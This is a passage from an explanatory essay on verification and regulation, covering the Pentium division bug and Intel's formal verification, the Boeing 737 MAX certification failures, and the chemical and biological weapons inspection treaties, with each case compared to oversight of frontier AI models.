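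The Pentium divided much as people do on paper, finding one digit of the answer, subtracting and repeating. To go faster, it worked in base 4 and looked up each digit, from −2 to 2, in a table. The negative digits let it correct a guess that was slightly too high, so the table needed only the first few bits of each number.

Later digits can correct an earlier one only within a limit. If *p* is what remains to be divided, *d* is the divisor and the table gives the digit *q*, the chip is left with *p* − *qd*. Together, the later digits can account for at most (2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …) × *d*, which is two thirds of *d*. Suppose *p* is close to 8/3 of *d*, the largest value it should ever reach. The digit 2 leaves about 2/3 of *d*, which the later digits can just cover. If the table gives 0 instead, about 8/3 of *d* remains, four times what they can cover, and the quotient comes out wrong.

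The table had 2,048 entries, and five of them held 0 instead of 2. Intel said in 1994 that an error in a script had left them out. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff examined the circuit under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, which he traced instead to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. If he is right, checking that the chip contained the table as defined would not have revealed the fault, and someone would have had to check the definition itself against the mathematics of division.

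Only about one division in nine billion went wrong on the faulty Pentium chips, and Intel estimated that an average user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. Intel's testers found the fault in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected new chips. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers and emailed others about them. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could persuade its engineers that they needed the accuracy. CNN reported the story on 22 November, IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip. The recall cost it $475 million.

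This was probably far more than the harm the fault did to users. Even full compensation would have set L, the developer's share of the harm in the two-developer game, at only 1. Angry customers and IBM's decision pushed Intel's share well above 1 without a court or a regulator, because the fault was easy to demonstrate. The same two numbers gave the same wrong answer on every affected chip, so Intel could not blame the user or dispute the evidence.

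### How far proof replaced testing at Intel

Formal verification of arithmetic has been a focus at Intel ever since the division fault, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), who work there. The company began with a research project on the Pentium Pro and extended the work to more of the chip in later designs. For the Core i7, it made proof the main pre-manufacture check on the execution cluster, the part of each processor core that carries out calculations (Kaivola, Ghughal et al., *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*, 2009).

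Their main technique was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator feeds particular numbers into a model of the circuit, while a symbolic simulator feeds in variables and works out a formula for each output. For a circuit that adds two bits *a* and *b*, the formula for the last digit of the sum is "1 exactly when *a* and *b* differ". Checking this formula covers all four combinations of *a* and *b* at once. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible input combinations, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

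The cluster implemented more than 2,700 different microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks its work. Verification took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at a time. A typical testing team for a cluster was about the same size or slightly smaller. Since a new processor design took more than 500 engineers two to three years, proof accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the labour.

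Intel's team still used ordinary tests early in the project and as a stopgap where proofs were late, but it dropped the large campaign of random tests that normally follows. Intel still relied on testing for the other clusters and for checks of the whole chip.

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster:

- In one case, the formal specification was incomplete.
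- In another, the team had not yet verified the relevant circuit when the design went to the factory.
- In the last, the cluster correctly followed an agreed protocol for working with another part of the chip, but the protocol itself was wrong.

The second bug came from unfinished proof work. The other two were errors in the engineers' specification of what the circuit should do, and the specification was also the weakest part of the valve controller's proof. Full-chip tests found two more problems that the proofs had missed.

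*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) says that Intel has comprehensively verified the execution engines in virtually all its Core projects for two decades. These proofs established that the engines calculate correctly, but a chip that calculates correctly can still leak data. Intel gave more attention to security after researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, vulnerabilities that let attackers extract secrets from processors. Bar Kama and Kaivola then used symbolic simulation in a new way and found previously unknown potential leaks in the execution cluster.

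Intel's experience is the best evidence here that a company in a competitive market will pay for proof. No law required its rivals to do the same. Kaivola and colleagues report that verification was competitive with testing on both time and cost, so it caused no delay that a rival could exploit. They are describing their own work, but Intel kept using the method for many years, which supports their account.

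### What the three had in common

In each case, engineers could write down what the system had to do, and those requirements changed little for years. A shutdown system has to recognise a limited list of dangerous conditions. A train controller has to keep trains apart and at safe speeds. Intel's processors have to run old software, and an international standard, IEEE 754, has defined their floating-point arithmetic since 1985. The specifications were long, but they covered only a small part of what a power station, a railway or a computer does.

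A frontier model has no comparable specification. People use it for tasks its developer never listed, and the developer may replace it within months. This gap is the most serious because neither a determined regulator nor a large budget can fill it. Formal methods remain an option for the software around the model, where RAND would already apply them. For instance, engineers can specify what a program that controls who may copy the model's weights must do, and that specification need not change with each release.

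In each case, a regulator or customer could also make it expensive to leave a system unverified. The Canadian regulator could keep a finished power station idle, RATP could refuse to run the trains, and IBM could stop shipping Pentium computers. Nothing in the technology prevents a government or a large customer from having the same power over a frontier model. Public anger is a less reliable substitute for that power than it was with the Pentium in 1994, because a chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and when someone acts on bad advice, it can be hard to show how much of the harm the model caused.

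Finally, the cost of proof was small compared with what depended on it, and Intel and the railway suppliers could spread it over many sales. Darlington had only four reactors, but C$4 million was little compared with the cost of keeping them idle. The developer of a frontier model should also be able to spread the cost, since one model can serve millions of customers. But Intel and the railway suppliers also saved money by reusing proofs and formal models from one product to the next, because the definitions of correct division and safe braking stayed the same. Retraining a neural network changes the weights that a proof about its behaviour depends on, so the developer may have to start the proof again for every new model.

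## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification under pressure from a rival

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has as much power over a new airliner as the Canadian regulator had over Darlington, because no American airline may carry passengers in a model it has not certified. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had developed the MAX in a hurry to keep up with a rival, and its employees did part of the checking for the FAA.

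### How the FAA certifies an airliner

The FAA first decides which regulations apply to a new design. The manufacturer then has to show that the design complies, using analysis, laboratory and simulator tests, and test flights. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that long, so the evidence consists largely of arguments about how often parts fail and how pilots respond when they do.

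The FAA delegates many of its findings to the manufacturer's staff. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" are paid by the company but act for the FAA when they check whether a design complies, and an FAA office oversees them. They know the aircraft better than an outsider could, but their careers depend on the company they are checking.

An updated model has a shorter route to certification than a new one. The 737 dates from 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA decided in 2012 that the MAX was a "significant product level change". The MAX therefore had to meet current regulations, except where Boeing could show that a change did not affect the area in question, or that compliance would add little safety or be impractical.

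Boeing used the last of these grounds to avoid fitting a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize warnings. Such systems had been common in new airliners since 1982. In an internal presentation, Boeing staff planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and wanted the finance department's help on "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument. Such exceptions can be reasonable, but Boeing stood to gain from this one and also supplied the cost estimate.

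### Airbus, American Airlines and the decision to keep the 737

In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, the European consortium Airbus, launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to make it up to 15 per cent more fuel-efficient. A month later James Albaugh, head of Boeing's airliner business, told employees that it was hard to find a business case for putting new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade.

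That spring, according to press accounts cited by the House committee, the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing changed its plan. In July, American ordered 260 Airbus jets and also committed to 100 737s with new engines. In August, Boeing announced the new model, with commitments for 496 from five airlines. One industry analyst estimated that developing a new aircraft would have cost about $10 billion, compared with about $3 billion for putting new engines on the 737.

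The update also appealed to airlines because, if the MAX handled like the previous 737, their pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing made this a design objective. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

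The two-developer game needs an adjustment to fit this rivalry, because Airbus also had to certify its aircraft. Boeing was losing orders to a company that would finish certification first, not to one that skipped it. A rule that binds both rivals removes the advantage of ignoring it, but each still gains by getting through it faster and with fewer changes to the product. Any safety feature that led the FAA to ask for simulator training would make the MAX less attractive to buyers.

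### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones, and the 737 sits low, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to rise, which could lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air.
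2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots did not have to do anything.
3. If the sensor still showed too high an angle afterwards, MCAS could push the nose down again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. Software that relies on one sensor will then push the nose down by mistake about that often. Software that acts only when both readings are high will do so only if both sensors fail in the same hour, or about once in 10 billion hours if the failures are independent. These figures are invented, and a common cause such as ice could affect both sensors, but they show how much safety a second reading can add.

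Because MCAS relied on a single sensor, the argument that it was safe depended on pilots responding to a fault in time. Federal guidance assumed that they would react within four seconds. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic".

MCAS also became more powerful during development. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let it move the stabiliser further at low speed, so that the MAX would meet the FAA's requirements on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

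### What Boeing knew and what the FAA knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, since Boeing had listed it briefly among the software changes in 2012. The House committee's investigators found that it knew much less about how the system could fail:

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2012** | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS | Investigators found no evidence that Boeing shared the result |
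| **June 2013** | Staff plan to call MCAS an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training | An authorized representative agreed to the plan; investigators found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
| **March 2016** | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS | Within hours, officials unaware of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
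| **June 2016** | A representative raises concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation | The representative did not pass the concerns on |
| **August 2017** | Boeing learns that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most MAX aircraft | The FAA learned of this only after the first crash |

At least four authorized representatives knew about the ten-second test. The committee notes that staying silent did not always break a rule, and that Boeing had no duty to give the FAA the test result. The investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the change to the manual. Even so, because of delegation, warnings reached the FAA's representatives and went no further.

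### The crashes and the grounding

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS shortly after take-off from Jakarta. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The aircraft had had the same problem the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised it and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log.

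In December 2018 the FAA estimated that MCAS, without a fix, could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet and kill more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, almost twice the estimated cost of the new aircraft it had decided not to build.

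### Schedule pressure and a valid certificate

The House report, written by Democratic staff, gives many examples of commercial pressure inside Boeing. Managers on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests on the aircraft's electronics to save money. Managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup estimate of airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorized representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

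Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked one foreign airline out of simulator training. In 2017 he wrote to a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$."

The FAA was also in a difficult position, because Boeing is the only American manufacturer of large airliners and a delay that protects passengers may also send orders to Europe. The House committee accuses the agency of regulatory capture and says FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for instance on protecting the 787 from lightning. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 43 per cent of the employees who replied thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

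A partisan report deserves some caution, but other investigators also found serious faults. A staff report from the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions even while the FAA was recertifying the MAX. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent agency, found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

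The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. A month before the second crash, an unfinished FAA review had likewise found no breach of the regulations, although it questioned some of the assumptions about pilots. An international panel that examined the MAX traced part of the problem to the certification process for updated models, which dealt well enough with separate changes but did not adequately consider how they worked together or how pilots would cope with the result.

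The certificate was therefore valid only under an assumption, much like the proof about the valve controller, which assumed that valves shut instantly. The case for MCAS assumed that pilots react in four seconds. Boeing had evidence against this assumption, but the rules did not require it to show the regulator.

### Reform, delegation and the criminal case

The House investigation led to bipartisan legislation, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021). The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and company supervisors may not interfere with them.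 The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating findings on critical systems.

The FAA continued to delegate design approvals to Boeing employees. In February 2021 it still did not oversee those employees thoroughly, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The agency agreed to carry out all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations (Shepardson, *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*, 2021).

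The 2020 law required a modern crew-alerting system on every airliner certified more than two years after it passed. At the deadline, Boeing was still seeking certification for two more versions of the MAX, and Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back from Boeing's staff the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume this work for some aircraft, in alternate weeks. That month it also proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, including interference with the independence of safety officials, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Before the crashes, the credit-rating agency Moody's had estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX.

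The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) recounts. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. The agreement was about to expire in January 2024 when a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement. The company said it would plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms.

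In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Boeing agreed to pay a fine of $243.6 million, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. In November, Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge because he believed he had no power to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public."

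An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Families have also sued in civil court. In one case, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

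### How far competition explains the failure

Boeing later changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training. It could have done all of this before the first flight, so technical difficulty does not explain why MCAS passed certification. Boeing's documents from the time also link the decisions to cost and training, and they are better evidence than the company's statements after the crashes.

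Competition with Airbus only partly explains the failure. Boeing's 787 was an entirely new design, yet after its batteries caught fire in 2013, accident investigators also found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate FAA oversight. Former employees trace these problems to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, they say, financial managers gained influence over engineers. Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded more testing.

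The fear of paying for an accident should have restrained Boeing. At $10 million per life, the deaths amounted to about $3.5 billion in harm, and Boeing lost several times that. As with Intel's faulty Pentium, the developer's share of the harm ended up well above 1. But liability can deter managers only from taking risks they know about. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the stronger MCAS, told the House committee's investigators that he had not known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

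The wider safety record counts against abolishing delegation. The House committee acknowledges that airline safety improved greatly over the two decades before the crashes, and the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff during that time. Delegation may not have caused the improvement, since better engines, training and accident investigation also made flying safer, but the record suggests that delegated checking can work for years, at least where designs are familiar and warnings reach the regulator.

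Foreign regulators provided a check that the FAA did not. They could close their markets to Boeing without harming a manufacturer of their own, and their citizens had more to fear from the MAX than Americans did, since only eight of the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight were American. The FAA's own forecast of 15 more crashes supported the European regulator's decision to ground the MAX, though that regulator might have had a motive to hurt Airbus's rival. But foreign regulators had also let the MAX fly until the second crash. To ground it earlier, they would have needed the evidence that Boeing had kept from the FAA.

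## Chemical and biological weapons: one inspection treaty accepted, one refused

Foreign regulators could ground the 737 MAX, but they had no right to search Boeing's offices for the test results that never reached the FAA. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, gives international inspectors a similar right to enter private chemical plants in member countries and check that the plants are not making weapons. American chemical companies helped write the inspection rules and then lobbied for them. Yet in July 2001 the United States refused a milder system of visits to drug factories and laboratories, which more than 50 other countries wanted to add to the Biological Weapons Convention.

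### How the chemical inspections work

The chemical treaty forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. It cannot also ban the ingredients, because industry needs nearly all of them. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a single chemical step turns it into mustard agent. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, the negotiators therefore sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how close each one is to a weapon and how much industry uses it. They also added a catch-all group for other organic chemicals.

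| Group | Example | Yearly output a plant must declare | Notice of a routine inspection | Usual limit on its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1: weapons and their final ingredients** | Sarin | 100 grams | 24 hours | Agreed for each site |
| **Schedule 2: some commercial use** | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| **Schedule 3: made in bulk** | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
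| **Other organic chemicals** | Many ordinary products | 30 or 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies above these thresholds send a yearly declaration to their own government, which passes it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors check the declarations through routine visits, which the treaty limits in number. A site with Schedule 2 chemicals can receive at most two inspections a year. For the last two groups in the table, a country with *n* declared sites receives at most 3 + 0.05*n* inspections a year, and never more than 20. A White House fact sheet, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) republished as *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, put about 1,800 American companies in the catch-all group. At 20 inspections a year, such a company could expect, on average, no more than one inspection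 every 90 years.

A member that suspects another of cheating can instead demand a challenge inspection, even at an undeclared site. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper from the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), describes routine visits as a way to build confidence and challenge inspections as the way to pursue an accusation. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the procedure is untested against a member that is cheating.

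Managed access protects a site's secrets during an inspection. As Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues describe it in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, the inspectors negotiate with the host government over what they will do and which parts of the site they will see. The host may take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect confidential information, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way.

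Suppose inspectors want to know whether a reactor has made thiodiglycol, but its control screen also shows the temperatures and timings that make the company's process cheaper than its rivals'. The manager can cover the screen but must then offer other evidence, such as a sample from the reactor or records of the raw materials fed into it. This works well when inspectors have a narrow question that they can answer with several kinds of evidence. A company hiding a violation can also cover the screen, so inspectors still have to judge whether the substitute is good enough.

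### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

The chemical industry had not always been so helpful. Part of it lobbied successfully against American ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Its attitude changed during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their image.

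In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical manufacturing capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the industry no longer made these weapons, so a ban would not reduce its sales. The association also expected to get a better treaty by joining the talks than by waiting for the result, and it knew that opposing a ban would look bad.

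Companies from several countries later advised the negotiators in Geneva and helped shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. The draft treaty mainly covered plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. In June 1991 the companies asked for random inspections of every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. Any one plant would then face a low risk of inspection, and foreign competitors would share the burden.

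The negotiators accepted only part of the chemical companies' proposal for wider inspections. The American government liked the idea at first, then worried about letting inspectors into some sensitive military sites. Some developing countries wanted to spare their young chemical industries. Competition helps explain why the companies wanted more inspection than governments did, since a company that expects inspectors at its own plants gains if they also visit its rivals.

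The companies worried most about losing trade secrets, because an inspector might come from a country with competing firms. According to the White House fact sheet, the industry tested the reporting and inspection procedures for itself. The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might increase industrial espionage only slightly, since spies had many other ways to get information. Experience so far supports this view. For the treaty's second review in 2008, ICCA reported no major problems with how the OPCW protected confidential information.

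The treaty also penalises countries that stay out. Three years after it came into force, members had to stop selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, and could sell them Schedule 3 chemicals only with a certificate of peaceful use. The negotiators had meant these limits for rogue states, but the limits would have hit American exporters if the United States had failed to ratify. The manufacturers' association estimated that $600 million of sales a year were at risk.

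That sum probably mattered less than it sounds. It was about 0.2 per cent of what the American chemical industry shipped in 1991, and the association had supported a ban since 1978, years before the negotiators settled the trade rules. In the two-developer game, a developer that verified alone lost sales to one that did not, but the treaty's trade limits make the plant outside the treaty lose sales instead. By January 2002 the treaty had 145 members, but Egypt, Iraq, North Korea and Syria were not among them despite the limits.

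Some of the checking also lapsed after the treaty took effect. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that the OPCW ran short of money in 2001, partly because members paid late. The OPCW carried out 197 of the 293 inspections it had planned, and only 12, or 29 per cent, of those planned at Schedule 3 plants. According to ICCA, in 2008 more than half the members still had not passed the national laws the treaty requires. Government neglect explains these gaps better than company resistance does.

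### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids members to develop or keep biological weapons but provides no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union joined but kept making them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak in the city.

Members began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, put forward a compromise text of more than 200 pages. It had three main parts:

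- **Declarations.** Each year, members would declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain production plants.
- **Visits.** Inspectors would visit declared sites at random, with at most 120 visits a year worldwide and seven in any one country. Up to four people would come for no more than two days. They could also visit a site to clear up questions about its declaration.
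- **Investigations.** If a member suspected a breach, it could ask for an investigation of a particular facility or of an outbreak in the field.

Random visits on this scale would have caught few cheats. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) assumes 2,500 declared sites worldwide. If inspectors spread 120 visits a year evenly among them, each site would have a 4.8 per cent chance of a visit in any year. A government that made weapons at one declared site for ten years would have a 39 per cent chance of receiving at least one random visit there. It could avoid these visits by using an undeclared site.

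Inspectors might also find no evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* explains that an army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon but only a small amount of a biological one. A modern fermenter can grow enough from a starter culture within days, and advanced drug plants have cleaning systems that could remove every trace within hours. Dangerous microbes also have legitimate uses in vaccines and research, so inspectors who found one might still have to guess its owner's intentions. The negotiators therefore hoped that more openness would deter cheating by making it harder to arrange. They did not try to match the confidence that nuclear or chemical inspections give.

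### What the drug companies would accept

The American drug makers' association, now called PhRMA, had backed ratification of the chemical treaty, so it did not oppose international inspection in principle. But that treaty placed little burden on the industry, because its strictest schedule affected only a few drug companies. The biological protocol would have brought inspectors into the industry's laboratories and factories. A 1999 bill in Congress noted that a single strain of bacteria can account for a large part of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions.

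An earlier visit had also gone badly. Under a 1992 agreement, Britain, the United States and Russia opened sites to one another to settle suspicions about biological weapons. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The State Department coordinated the visit poorly, which left drug companies warier of foreign inspectors. Chemical companies, by contrast, had been able to try out inspections on their own terms.

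In August 2000, members of PhRMA and FAS, a group that favoured strong verification, published the joint paper by Klotz and colleagues. Both groups supported yearly declarations, and investigations where there was evidence of a breach. FAS also considered visits without an accusation essential, but the companies thought their value did not outweigh the risk to trade secrets and reputations. Both groups wanted managed access at every inspection, with the site's manager rather than a government official deciding what the inspectors could see. They also wanted companies to approve any declaration about their own plants and to comment on proposed inspectors.

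Concern for reputation could equally be an argument for tougher inspections. Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, ran exercises with experts to see how the protocol would work. According to Zanders and colleagues, she concluded that inspections gentle enough to suit the companies would be too weak to clear innocent ones of suspicion, and that an ambiguous report might hurt a company more than a full inspection.

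### The American refusal

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that his government could not support the protocol, even with changes. The State Department published his speech in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). He gave three main grounds:

- **The protocol would not catch cheats.** The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.
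- **It would endanger biodefence.** Full declarations would reveal secrets about how the country protected itself, while exemptions would give cheats somewhere to hide.
- **It would expose trade secrets.** Even the capacity or layout of a plant could tell a competitor about its market and costs. A company that used its right to cover things up might also attract suspicion.

Mahley thought the chemical treaty was a poor model for a biological one. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of plants make them, using equipment that inspectors can recognise. But a government could use almost any sizeable biological facility for weapons work.

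Pearson and colleagues called the American assessment illogical. They said the protocol aimed to list only the most relevant facilities, not every relevant one. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. They also accused the United States of comparing the protocol with a perfect system instead of with the existing treaty, under which countries made only patchy voluntary reports. American negotiators had asked for weaker rules, including fewer declarations of biodefence sites, and their government then complained that the declarations would be incomplete.

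### Which ground carried most weight

The critics' most convincing argument is about trade secrets. In September 2000 Mahley himself had told Congress that the country had so far lost no sensitive commercial or security information through chemical inspections, and that he was confident such information could be protected equally well in biological ones. Other governments had held eleven practice visits, two of them at biodefence sites, and Pearson and colleagues say these showed minimal risk. None took place in the United States, although the 1999 bill had proposed trials with American companies.

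Pearson and colleagues also point out that seven visits a year would add little to the 22,000 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration. The comparison is a little unfair, because FDA inspectors work for the American government, while the protocol's inspectors might have come from a competitor's country.

The American case was stronger on detection. The protocol would have been better than nothing at revealing what governments chose to declare, but it would not necessarily have caught a determined cheat, and a clean report might even have helped one look innocent. The doubts also predated the George W. Bush administration. According to Zanders and colleagues, the United States had said since 1991 that nobody could verify the biological treaty. Yet in 1994 it proposed a binding system with short-notice inspections.

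Six weeks after Mahley voiced his worry about biodefence, *New York Times* journalists revealed several secret American projects. In one, called Clear Vision, the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. In another, called Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had assembled a plant in the Nevada desert that could produce biological weapons, although it made only harmless substitutes. The government had declared neither project to the treaty's other members, but maintained that both were defensive and therefore legal. Zanders and colleagues call their legality questionable, and say the United States rejected the protocol partly because it wanted to keep such work away from inspectors.

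Bacchus also supports the American argument about detection. The agency bought its equipment on the open market to see whether the purchases would form a pattern that could reveal a secret weapons plant, and it found no such pattern. The whole project cost $1.6 million, so almost any government could afford a plant of this kind.

The drug companies had some influence on the outcome, but they did not ask for it. Their demands for managed access helped weaken the proposed inspections, which made it easier for officials to dismiss the protocol as useless. The companies had accepted declarations and investigations, however, so a government acting mainly for them could have offered to sign if the other countries dropped the random visits. Instead, Mahley rejected the text regardless of any changes, and in December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. Most of the responsibility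 lies with the government, because industries can be expected to resist regulation and it is the government's job to decide whether national security justifies the burden.

A change of president may also have mattered. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, disagreed. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that she said the administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Harris was defending her own work, and disagreements between departments had often deadlocked Clinton's policy. But her account at least suggests that the three grounds did not make refusal inevitable.

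Rivalry between states also made agreement harder in other ways. In return for accepting inspections, Iran and some other countries wanted Western governments to give up their joint export controls on biological equipment. Early in 2001, China objected to the information it would have to declare, and Russia disputed the definitions. But by July, nearly all the countries in the talks accepted Tóth's text as a basis for agreement. Some may have found this easier because they expected the United States to refuse.

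Tóth saw no point in continuing without a country that had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. In November 2002 members settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects, such as national laws and laboratory security. Twenty years later they set up a working group whose subjects again include verification. The convention still has no inspectors in 2026, though President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system.

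### Which treaty AI resembles

AI has something in common with both chemistry and biology:

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dual use** | Most ingredients have civilian uses, but the weapons have almost none | The same microbe can serve a vaccine or a weapon | The same model can help a chemist or a poisoner |
| **Visible facilities** | Plants with recognisable equipment | Almost any sizeable laboratory | Very large data centres for training, much smaller ones for running a copy |
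| **Value of secrets** | Details of the production process | Sometimes a single strain | Model weights and training methods |
| **Ease of hiding** | Low, because an army needs tonnes | High, because small amounts are enough and traces vanish | Low for training, high for a copied model |

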